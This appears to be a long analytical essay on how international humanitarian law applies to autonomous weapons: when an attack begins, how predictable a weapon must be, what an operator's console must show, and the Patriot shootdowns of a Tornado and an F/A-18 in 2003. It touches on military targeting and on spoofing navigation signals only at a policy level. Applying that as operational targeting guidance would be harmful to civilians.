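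A lawful weapon can be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of someone who activates a weapon without knowing whether anything in the area other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. The weapon might hit only enemy vehicles, but its user would have no grounds to expect that. Schmitt and Thurnher also consider an attack indiscriminate if civilian aircraft may be present and the user leaves off the sensors that would let the weapon recognise them.

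### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) is the nearest thing in the treaty to a duty to monitor. It requires people to stop or pause an attack once a problem with the target or with the expected civilian harm "becomes apparent". They can do this only if they learn of the problem and have a way to act on it.

Taken alone, the duty to cancel an attack when a change becomes apparent would never require a commander to stop if they never looked at the target area. Other rules prevent this. Article 57(2)(a) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify targets, and Article 57(1) requires constant care throughout the operation. The ICRC infers that people have to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own; if they were, the continuing duty to cancel would serve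 no purpose.

Lawyers who reject much of the ICRC's position still accept a good part of this. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that IHL does not require human judgement in targeting, but he also treats constant care as a continuing duty. He cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a set of rules written by a group of experts that included him. Under those rules, constant care requires situational awareness at all times, not just during preparation. The manual is not a treaty and was written for cyber operations, but the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) covers all military operations.

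The ICRC concludes from the duty to cancel an attack that designers must build autonomous weapons so that users can follow the circumstances, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. If a weapon does not allow this, it needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it. The ICRC therefore accepts that a weapon users cannot recall may be lawful. But it says that a self-destruct timer alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that a commander cannot use the weapon's speed to excuse a failure to intervene. If the force could feasibly have used a weapon that a person could stop, the commander may have been obliged to choose it.

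Jensen holds that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on information from outside or from their own sensors. The obvious objection is that soldiers have always used weapons they cannot call back. Jensen agrees that nobody can cancel some attacks once they have begun, and he quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who trace the problem back to the catapult. The law has never required artillery shells to be recallable, but an autonomous weapon may spend hours looking for a target, which a shell does not do.

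On that reading, the weapon may cancel the attack itself. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Harpy already breaks off its attack automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. But this doesn't help if a bus parks next to a radar that is still transmitting. Automatic cancellation works only for changes that the designers thought of and the sensors can detect.

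### When does the attack begin?

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49(1) defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. This definition is fairly easy to apply to a rifle, but when a weapon searches for hours and may strike several times, lawyers disagree about when the attack starts and whether it counts as one attack or many.

The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack, but treats several strikes fired at the same target at once as a single attack. It considers each attack to begin when a person activates the weapon. People must therefore make all the required judgements about every possible strike at activation. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies from activation, because each attack is already under way while the weapon searches for targets.

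It gives two reasons for choosing activation. The first is that humans have to make the legal assessments, and with these weapons they can do so only before activation. This argument is nearly circular, since it works only for someone who already accepts that humans must make all the assessments. The second is that a 1996 protocol on landmines set a precedent by applying several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, although the mine may not explode for years.

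Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, thinks activation is the wrong moment for most of these duties. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that decision covers. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that enemy air-defence radars of certain types are military objectives. The munition does all or part of each of the other tasks. Nobody can confirm the target at launch because the munition has not yet selected a specific radar.

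Sari has good support for the view that the duty concerns individual targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges looked at the people targeted in specific incidents and did not accept that the kind of zone an attack fell in could make it lawful. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that verification continues after a target is put on an approved list, because staff have to keep reassessing it until the attack. So for Sari the duty to verify continues after launch. The same is true of proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before the weapon has chosen one.

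Other writers place the beginning of the attack later, when the weapon selects a target or releases force. If they are right, the planners' duties continue through the search and must be met just before the strike, when there may be no person involved. Either the weapon has to carry out those duties, or a person has to rejoin the process, or nobody can lawfully use the weapon. One scholar whom Sari cites concludes that counting each firing as a separate attack essentially rules out autonomous systems. A later start also weakens the duty to cancel an attack, since only seconds may pass between target selection and impact. The duty of constant care would still apply, because it covers military operations generally, whether or not an attack has begun.

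Whether a weapon's strikes count as one attack or several affects proportionality. Suppose a weapon will probably destroy ten missile launchers, nine in empty country and one beside an occupied block of flats. If this is one attack, the commander weighs the deaths in the flats against the value of all ten launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs those deaths against the value of the one launcher beside the flats, and that strike is much more likely to be disproportionate. The ICRC allows users to consider the wider advantage only where the strikes belong together, for example when several munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system. Without a limit like this, a commander could justify almost any strike by keeping the weapon active for longer and adding more targets.

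### The reasonable commander

None of the articles discussed here mentions predictability, although the UN expert group's draft text of June 2026 does. Opponents of the ICRC's argument consider this absence significant. They think the argument turns a useful quality in a weapon into a legal condition that states never accepted.

Schmitt and Thurnher, writing at the US Naval War College, hold that the legal test of a commander's decision is whether it was reasonable at the time. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, and five would not be excessive, the attack does not become disproportionate because fifteen people unpredictably die. Soldiers do not have to be perfect, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason to demand perfection when a commander uses a machine. They also argue that people still exercise judgement over these weapons, but do so earlier, when they program the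 weapon and decide to launch it. For example, they might set the number of civilian casualties they would accept for destroying a tank, and the weapon would not fire if the expected number were higher.

Sari recounts that one draft of the treaty would have required planners to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this duty would be absolute and unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring planners to do everything "feasible", meaning whatever is practically possible in the circumstances. The ICRC's current statement that users must ensure that any and all possible strikes comply with the law is close to the wording the negotiators rejected. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than the treaty, but its allowance for "reasonably foreseeable" changes removes most of that difference.

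Even a standard of reasonableness requires predictability, because a commander cannot reasonably expect five deaths without some basis for the number. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves require the commander to understand the weapon's physical limits and the values that people have programmed into it. They add that launching the weapon is generally less reasonable the longer it will operate after a person last adjusted it, because the result is more likely to surprise the commander. Their 2013 article describes fully autonomous weapons as still at the design stage, but their point about operating time applies well to the loitering munitions of 2026.

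If commanders are judged only by what they could foresee, they might have a better excuse when an opaque weapon makes a mistake than when a simple one does, because an unpredictable weapon's mistakes are harder to foresee. The ICRC's answer is that launching a weapon without knowing what might trigger it is itself an indiscriminate attack. This seems right, because soldiers already have to know what can affect ordinary weapons. Someone who drops a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can block the laser, just as someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to know how darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys affect its sensors.

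A further objection concerns human control, since Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen would want a machine to apply the rules if it could do so better than a person.

Sari argues that the ICRC has to give up its claim that people can never delegate legal judgements to machines. If only people could make legal judgements about targets, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, because nobody can verify the individual target at activation and so nobody could ever complete the duty. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

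The ICRC could reply that users can sometimes verify individual targets as a group. If they know that every object that could trigger the weapon in a patch of sea is an enemy warship, they have in effect verified each one, whichever the weapon attacks. This works only where users know everything in the area and nothing else can enter unnoticed. It does not resolve Sari's dilemma on an open road. The ICRC's standard therefore fits the narrow uses it would permit better than the wider ones armed forces are moving towards.

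Even if Sari is right that legal tasks can be delegated to a weapon, users still have to be able to predict what it will do. He accepts delegation only if the system can verify targets well enough to remove the level of doubt that would make an attack unlawful, and if the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, people have to take part where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. Someone therefore has to know before launch how well the machine verifies targets in the surroundings where it will be used. Delegation makes predictability of process more important because no person will check the result.

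Sari sees three ways to handle the duties that remain after launch, and each has a drawback. The weapon can send information back to a person who makes the judgement, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, but lawyers widely agree that current AI cannot weigh proportionality. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful and may be impossible where almost every target has some civilian property nearby.

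### A convoy on the road

Suppose a commander activates a vehicle-hunting weapon at 10:00 to search 20 kilometres of road for enemy troop carriers until 14:00. That morning's drone images showed no civilian traffic. At 11:30, thirty buses and lorries carrying people out of a besieged town turn on to the road. If the weapon mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for troop carriers, and its errors are independent, it has about one chance in four of misidentifying at least one of the thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%). If the lorries are a model that the software confuses with a troop carrier, an error is close to certain.

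Whether the launch was lawful depends on what the commander could have known at 10:00. If this was the only road out of a town under siege, the commander could have foreseen civilian vehicles. One of the ICRC's examples of an indiscriminate attack is activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. If the convoy came this way only because a bridge on another road collapsed at 11:00, a reasonable commander might not have foreseen it, and the launch could have been lawful even if the weapon destroyed a bus. But a one-hour search would have ended before the convoy arrived, so the commander would also have to explain why the search had to last four hours.

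Now suppose the operator sees the convoy at 11:30 and has a working link to the weapon. Article 57(2)(b) requires her to cancel or suspend the attack, because the weapon might attack the buses, which are not military objectives, or might correctly attack a troop carrier as the buses pass it and kill a disproportionate number of civilians. She can suspend the search until the convoy has gone, or move the boundary, without abandoning the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested a similar measure in 2013, in which operators might remotely adjust a weapon's thresholds after reports of displaced civilians.

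If the link works but a patrol's report about the convoy never reaches the operator, nothing has become apparent to her, so she has not broken the duty to cancel the attack. The force may still have failed to take constant care under Article 57(1), because somebody should have made sure that such reports reached the person who could stop the weapon.

Without a communications link to the weapon, nobody can cancel the attack, so the legal question is whether the choice of weapon was lawful. If the commander could feasibly have used a weapon with a link, Article 57(2)(a) may have required it. If jamming made a link impossible, the forecast made at 10:00 had to be reliable enough to use for four hours without correction.

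On either view of when an attack begins, the commander had to know at 10:00 what would be on the road or how the weapon would treat it. For the ICRC, the attack on whatever the weapon strikes began at 10:00, so the commander had to make the judgement then. For Sari, the duty to verify still applies at 11:30 because nobody has yet verified any vehicle on the road, and without a link only the weapon can carry it out. If the weapon cannot reliably tell a bus from a troop carrier, the commander should not have launched it where buses might appear.

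### How much predictability is enough

The law requires users to have reasonable grounds, when they launch, for judging that whatever the weapon strikes will be a lawful target and that civilian harm will not be excessive. It does not require them to predict which object the weapon will strike or to be certain that every strike will be lawful. The ICRC itself proposes a treaty rule under which a user must be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate, which is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's reasonable commander standard.

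States disagree on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful, as the standards Sari collects show. Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Under a 1987 ICRC commentary, an attacker should seek more information even when the doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers dismiss as unrealistic in war.

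Suppose the imaginary weapon from the earlier calculation, which correctly matches 95% of true targets and wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles, searches an area with 5 true targets and 200 civilian vehicles. About 70% of its matches will be right. Each match is therefore more likely than not to be a lawful target, which would meet Norway's standard, though it is hard to call 70% reasonable certainty. But if the weapon attacks everything it matches, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it will attack at least one civilian vehicle during the search is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A commander who knows that figure should expect to hit a civilian vehicle. The weapon fails when the whole search is assessed, even though each strike passes separately, which is the best argument for the ICRC's insistence on assessing all possible strikes together. With only 20 civilian vehicles, the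 chance falls to about 18%, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the launch would be lawful.

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm that a misidentification would cause. A force defending a ship from an incoming missile can accept more doubt than one hunting lorries that pose no immediate threat. The standard also depends on what is feasible, so it becomes stricter as equipment improves. A bad forecast is harder to excuse if the commander had a data link and a spare surveillance drone.

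## What must the operator be able to monitor?

The operator who saw the convoy at 11:30 could suspend the search only because engineers had given the weapon a data link and her a view of the road. They had to decide what her console would show long before anyone knew about a convoy. They were working to a requirement that operators be able to monitor both the weapon and its environment, which is hard to meet. A console can show too much or too little, and the weapon often supplies most of the information on it.

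### Control by design and control in use

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) gives the fullest version of this requirement. The panel was a group of engineers, lawyers, scientists and military analysts who advised the UN expert group from outside. According to iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), it began work in March 2017 and planned to finish in June 2022. The German foreign ministry funded the panel, but the panel did not speak for the German government.

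The panel presented an early form of its scheme in Geneva in April 2018. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that Marcel Dickow, one of the speakers, separated "control by design" from "control in use". Control by design consists of technical features that let people control the machine, such as its interface. Control in use consists of the procedures people follow. Both need situational understanding, which covers the state of the weapon as well as its environment, and both need a way to intervene. The examples in this table are illustrations, not the panel's own:

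| | Understanding the situation | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | The weapon sends its mode, position and camera image to a console | The console has a stop command that works in flight |
| **Control in use** | Orders name the person who watches the console and say what to look for | Orders say who may stop the attack, and on what grounds |

A force can get one row right and the other wrong. A weapon may send excellent video to a console that nobody has orders to watch, and an order to look for civilians every ten minutes achieves nothing if the weapon sends no pictures. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) points out that an arms seller therefore cannot guarantee how much control the buyer's soldiers will exercise. It describes control by design as deliberate choices that restrict what a weapon can do, especially in selecting and attacking targets. On that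 reading, engineers can sometimes improve control by leaving a function out.

The most demanding arrangement Dickow described combines frequent situational understanding with a human action to start each attack. The least demanding offers no immediate understanding or way to intervene. Anja Dahlmann, another speaker, called this "boxed autonomy", because people gather all the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the machine follows preset rules if it detects a fault. A Harpy in autonomous mode comes close to this. In a later statement to the 2019 expert group, iPRAW cautioned that limits on time and space may help a commander contain problems but don't make the system itself more predictable. In the terms used earlier, these limits improve predictability of effects but not of process.

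The 2019 statement also gives the panel's clearest account of monitoring. During the operation, the operator must be aware of the environment and the system's mode. The environment matters because civilians may enter the area, or a combatant may surrender or be wounded. People supervise the system to detect a malfunction or hacking before it causes catastrophic harm. iPRAW does not expect operators to understand the software, but it wants the interface to let them understand why the system produced a particular outcome. If something fails, the system should immediately stop using force and show what the operator needs to do.

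### The state of the weapon

"Mode" is the only item of weapon information that the panel's statement names. An operator supervising a weapon that hunts vehicles along a road would need several more:

| Information | What the operator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Mode | Whether the weapon will wait for approval or strike by itself |
| Position | Whether it is still inside the approved area |
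| Health | Whether a sensor, the navigation or the link has degraded |
| Active target profile | Which kinds of object can trigger a strike now |
| Current track | Which object the weapon is following |
| Remaining time and area | How long, and where, it can still strike |
| Confidence of identification | How well the object fits the profile |

The operator must first be able to see which mode the weapon is in, because the mode changes the meaning of everything else on the screen. The same track can be a request for a decision in one mode and a warning of an imminent strike in another. UNIDIR cites research on cars that found a dangerous zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is more automated than it is. With a weapon, it may be worse to think the system is less automated than it is, because an operator who believes it is waiting for her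 approval will take her time and may miss the chance to stop a strike.

The name of a target profile can also mislead the operator. Minor (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems that Apply Force*, uses the term "remainder objects" for things that fit a profile but that the designers did not have in mind. An anti-vehicle mine represents a military vehicle as a weight above roughly 150 kilograms, so its remainder objects include many civilian vehicles. If a console labels a profile "troop carriers", which is what the designers intended it to match, the operator also needs to know if it matches a certain model of bus.

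Confidence is the hardest item to display honestly. UNIDIR asks whether an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target is enough to attack, and what the remaining 13% means. The figure may also not hold on the road in question. If engineers calibrated the score on test images in which half the vehicles were military, 87% of the test vehicles with that score were military, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1. On a road with 5 true targets and 200 civilian vehicles, the odds that a vehicle is a target are only 5 to 200 before the system scores it. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 6, so a vehicle with a score of 87% would be a true target only about 14% of the time. With 20 civilian vehicles on the road, the figure would be about 63%.

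A console could correct for this if it had a reasonable estimate of the traffic, so a reliable confidence score for the weapon depends on good information about the surroundings. Even a corrected score would cover only the type of vehicle, not whether the soldiers in a troop carrier were trying to surrender.

### The surroundings

In the environment, the operator must be able to monitor civilians, both those approaching the area and those already beside a target. She also needs to know the positions of friendly forces, including any that have left their planned route.

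Weather and jamming affect both what happens on the ground and how much the operator can trust other information. Fog that slows a convoy may also prevent the camera from showing it. If jamming cuts off a feed, the operator may mistake the lack of detections for an empty road, so the console has to distinguish "nothing detected" from "nothing received".

The last item, changes since planning, is easy to overlook because a sensor can't detect it. The operator can see what has changed only if the console still holds the earlier picture of the situation. UNIDIR values interfaces partly because they let people intervene when events on the ground undermine the assumptions behind a plan. People can do this only if someone has written those assumptions down. If the commander approved a search because the road was empty at 09:40 and a parallel road was open, the console should include both facts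 and bring them to the operator's attention when a bridge on the parallel road is reported to have collapsed.

The operator needs to see when each piece of information was collected. If civilian vehicles turn on to a quiet road at random, on average two an hour, and a drone finds the road empty at 09:40, the chance that no vehicle has turned on to it by 11:10 is about 5% (*e*⁻³). A map that still showed an empty road at 11:10 would probably be wrong. The map would be more useful if it shaded each stretch of road by the time since it was last observed.

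### Seeing through the weapon's own sensors

All this assumes that the information is right. A remote operator may see the target area only through the weapon's own sensors or the software that analyses their data. UNIDIR notes that remote operators' entire sensory connection to their machine runs through the interface. A sensor error may therefore mislead both the weapon and the person checking it.

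How many of a weapon's mistakes the operator can catch depends on what the weapon sends her. Suppose a weapon with an infrared camera mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. If her console shows only a symbol labelled "troop carrier", she has nothing to check the software's conclusion against. If it shows the infrared image, she may notice a row of windows that the software missed. But if dust and heat have blurred the bus into a warm box, she will see only that box. She may then feel more confident in the identification, because a person has now "confirmed" it.

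A human check is weaker when the operator sees only what the weapon's camera sees. In a hypothetical case, a weapon wrongly identifies 10 civilian vehicles as targets. An operator with a separate, clear view catches 90% of these mistakes, which leaves one on average. If she has only the weapon's camera, and six of the mistakes come from images so poor that they would fool anyone, she catches none of those six and 90% of the other four. On average, 6.4 mistakes remain. Both arrangements include a human check, but the first removes 90% of the mistakes and the second removes 36%.

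Information about the weapon has the same weakness. An enemy who transmits false satellite navigation signals could make a munition calculate a position five kilometres from its true one. The munition would report the false position, and the console would show it inside the boundary. The munition's health indicators might all be normal, because nothing on board has broken. A ground radar tracking the munition would reveal the discrepancy.

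An independent source is unlikely to be wrong in the same way and at the same time as the weapon's seeker. A second drone with a daylight camera would show the colour of the bus and any markings on its roof. While the seeker points at a possible target, the second drone can also watch the road behind it, where the next thirty vehicles are coming from. People on the ground can report things that no camera would show, such as that a town is evacuating.

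Few sources are completely independent. Fog will degrade the images from two infrared cameras alike, and if the same software labels both video feeds, it may mislabel the same lorry in both. The operator must also be sure that both feeds show the same vehicle. At 60 kilometres an hour a lorry travels about 170 metres in ten seconds, so on a busy road a short delay in one feed can put a different lorry in the frame. A second source also requires an aircraft, a share of the radio bandwidth and some of the operator's attention.

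The information the operator monitors will sometimes contradict the weapon, so a force needs to decide beforehand how to respond. Holding fire is the natural rule for a loitering munition, and it fits iPRAW's call for an immediate halt when something fails. But an enemy could then stop the weapon by using decoys or jamming to create contradictions. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may be too dangerous. Firing despite a contradiction also puts civilians at less risk in that case, since few civilian objects behave like incoming missiles.

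This argument for independent sources comes from reasoning about how errors combine, not from weapons trials. The more mistakes the sources share, the smaller the benefit. A military force could measure how many they share by comparing the sources in exercises where it knows what every vehicle is.

### What the interface does to the information

Correct sensor data can still mislead an operator if the display presents it poorly. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. UNIDIR attributes this partly to an overly complex display that falsely gave the ship's controllers the impression that the aircraft was descending towards them.

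Ioana Puscas's study for UNIDIR draws on published research and interviews with specialists, including Mica Endsley. Many of its examples come from cars, and it reports no weapons experiments of its own. Its findings are therefore more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

A display can overload its operator with information. Engineers traditionally put on the screen whatever they considered essential, whereas designers who start from the user first find out what an operator needs to know for the task. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it at things without attending to the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, so the designers looked for interfaces that removed those controls. A person supervising an autonomous weapon similarly needs to know, for example, who is near the object it is about to hit,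 and the layout should let her see this without piecing it together from several windows.

The simplest screen is not necessarily the best. The 2012 version of the US military's directive on autonomous weapons required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. UNIDIR worries that people will read such language as a request for simplicity. Many specialists think that a tidy display hides a system's complexity without reducing it. For example, if a single light summarises the state of five sensors and turns from green to amber, the operator still has to find out which sensor has failed.

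The study distinguishes transparency, a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, a later account of why it did something. Transparency is arguably more valuable during an operation, according to the study, because it supports immediate decisions. Explanations are more useful in reviews after a mission, when there is time for them and they can improve an operator's mental model of how the system behaves.

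Much of that mental model has to come from training. UNIDIR quotes an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who concluded that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Crews need to learn where the system is most vulnerable, but engineers tend to demonstrate it where it works best. Crews also carry over habits from the previous interface. Software that keeps learning makes training harder, because it will learn different things in the field than it did while the crew was training on it.

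Designers can build some help into the console. The study recommends cues that show the current mode and the limits of what the automation can handle, along with support for the operator when taking over. One of its interviewees suggested that a system should be able to signal when it needs input or is uncertain, which would be better than labeling every object with equal confidence. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warns that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit overrides can make human intervention symbolic. None of these features will keep a bored operator alert for hours.

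### How much does the operator have to know?

The strictest standard comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want to keep weapons under human control. ICRAC (2018) told the UN expert group that a commander or operator should ideally have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area for each and every attack". That person should also be able to perceive and react to anything that has changed since planning.

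Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, places this standard on a scale of five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
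5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Full awareness belongs to level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal. A supervised autonomous weapon is at level 4 and an unsupervised one at level 5, which ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* declares unacceptable. To meet the standard, a console would have to show the whole target area live at the time of every attack, and the operator would need time to think about what she saw. No console could do this for a weapon whose purpose is to find targets that nobody has located. For such weapons, the requirement of full awareness is more a reason not to build them than a design specification. Taken literally, it would also rule out much ordinary warfare, since pilots and gunners do not have full awareness either. The 2018 statement partly allows for this by saying "ideally".

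Article 36 asks for less. According to Minor's summary, it requires that the user have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use, and that there be timely human judgement and the potential for timely intervention. A commander can get much of this information before launch from a planning screen that shows the search area and lists the remainder objects likely to be inside it. That may be enough for some weapons, such as the BONUS artillery shell, which Minor describes as releasing two submunitions that search about 32,000 square metres for vehicles. The search is brief and happens soon after firing, so what the commander knew at launch will usually still be true. In a four-hour search, information that was accurate at launch could be useless by the end, and the standard does not specify how often it must be updated.

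Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject the search for a single formula for meaningful human control, because any such formula will be too permissive for some weapons or too restrictive for others. Dahlmann, in the same volume as Minor, also doubts that one form of control can suit every combination of weapon, task and environment.

An example from iPRAW's 2019 statement shows why. Two defensive systems both select and attack targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at the place they came from. The panel thinks that design and continued supervision could provide enough control over the interceptor. The counterattack requires someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement first, because the enemy may have set up the launcher in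 a schoolyard. The two systems could share a radar and most of their software, but they need different displays:

| Standard | Display for the interceptor | Display for the counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| Full awareness | Every object in the surrounding airspace, with time to consider each one | A complete live view of the launch site before every shot |
| Accurate information | Known limits of the profile, air traffic expected, a stop control | The same, plus the best available information about the launch site |
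| Awareness fitted to the weapon and its use | Mode, tracks, friendly and civilian aircraft, a stop control | A recent view of the launch site from a separate source, and no firing without it |

The fitted standard requires the most monitoring where the risk to civilians is greatest, and it matches the law better than the other standards. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland observes that IHL does not explicitly prescribe any type or degree of intervention, a term he uses to include receiving information about what the weapon is doing. Personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally have in the operation, so the amount required will vary from one operation to another.

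If monitoring requirements are fitted to each weapon, the armed force that wants to use the weapon will often be the one setting them. A force could classify a vehicle-hunting munition as low-risk because its first users operate in deserts, then keep the same console when the munition is used in suburbs. A uniform standard is harder to manipulate, but adding a fixed minimum to the tailored approach would also reduce the problem. For any weapon that searches where civilians may appear, the minimum could require a live indication of mode and track, a dated picture of the area, and at least one source of information that does not come from the weapon. With the operator's basic need for information settled, States could argue about what to add for particular weapons.

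### Explanations or known limits?

When a weapon marks a bus as a troop carrier, its interface could also show the operator what led to that result. Explainable AI researchers have developed many ways to do this, from charts of probabilities to displays of which input features most influenced the result. The best argument for these methods is that they can let the operator see when a match was made for a bad reason. If the display highlights the tyre tracks behind a vehicle instead of the vehicle, the operator has grounds to distrust the match, even though the label and score look the same as usual.

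UNIDIR lists several reasons to be cautious about explanations. They can overwhelm people with detail or reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works. Different users may interpret the same explanation differently. An explanation can also persuade an operator who ought to check further. In intense combat, it is one more thing to read in the few seconds before a strike. One of the study's interviewees also raised a concern about fairness, that if a system explained itself fully, the operator who had seen the explanation might take all the blame for an error.

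Information about uncertainty is more helpful. UNIDIR reports studies in which it improved people's performance, including how well they took over from the system. These studies did not involve people supervising weapons in combat, and the misleading 87% shows that the form of the information matters. Still, the result makes sense, because an operator deciding whether to stop a strike needs to know whether the software is often wrong in this kind of case more than she needs to know how it reached its answer.

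When an operator has only seconds to check a match, a short list of the weapon's known limits may be more useful than an explanation. If testers have found that the weapon confuses a certain flatbed truck with a missile launcher, the console can show a warning whenever a match has roughly the truck's length and outline. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control first of all on knowledge of the weapon system, and a warning like this gives the operator such knowledge in a form they can use in five seconds.

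A track record helps in a similar way if it comes from similar surroundings and includes enough cases. If 31 of a weapon's last 40 matches in farmland were right, the observed rate is 78%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low sixties to the high eighties. Neither a track record nor a list of limits covers a failure nobody has seen before. Explanations are most likely to be useful in these cases, because a strange reason for a match may be the only sign that something is wrong.

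Explanations are most useful to engineers and crews between missions, when they have time to study why the weapon made a mistake and can add what they learn to the list of limits. iPRAW's demand that operators understand why the system produced an outcome can be read as requiring only that the console show, during a mission, which profile matched, on which sensor, and whether the case falls within a known limit. An elaborate explanation would not have helped with the blurred bus, because it would have drawn on the same infrared image and given plausible reasons for classifying the bus as a troop carrier.

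## How well do people supervising automated weapons know what is happening?

Even a well-designed console helps only if its operator takes in what it shows and doubts the system when there is reason to. Much of the public evidence on how well operators do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their mistakes almost second by second.

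### A Tornado that looked like a missile

American Patriot batteries went to the 2003 Iraq war to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that they had no general air-defence role. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as the Patriot's.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake to the Patriot's software. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation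 missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all the coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

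The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, and the board did have statements from American witnesses. More time would have given the crew little new information, but waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training, however, taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

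### The second look

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check before the system fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes this change in his study *Patriot Wars* (2017).

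On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself. An interceptor launched, searched for the nonexistent missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

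The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary that differs in an important way from Hawley's account of the order to fire. In the summary, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre. A second battery then made the same mistake, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas in Hawley's account the person who gave the order did not understand it as one. Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, and his account also explains why the operators saw a missile at all, which the summary does not.

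In both accounts, people were mistaken about something basic. According to Hawley, the director was wrong about the mode, while according to the summary, the operators treated two reports as independent when both came from the same type of radar and software.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

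### Why the crews trusted the system

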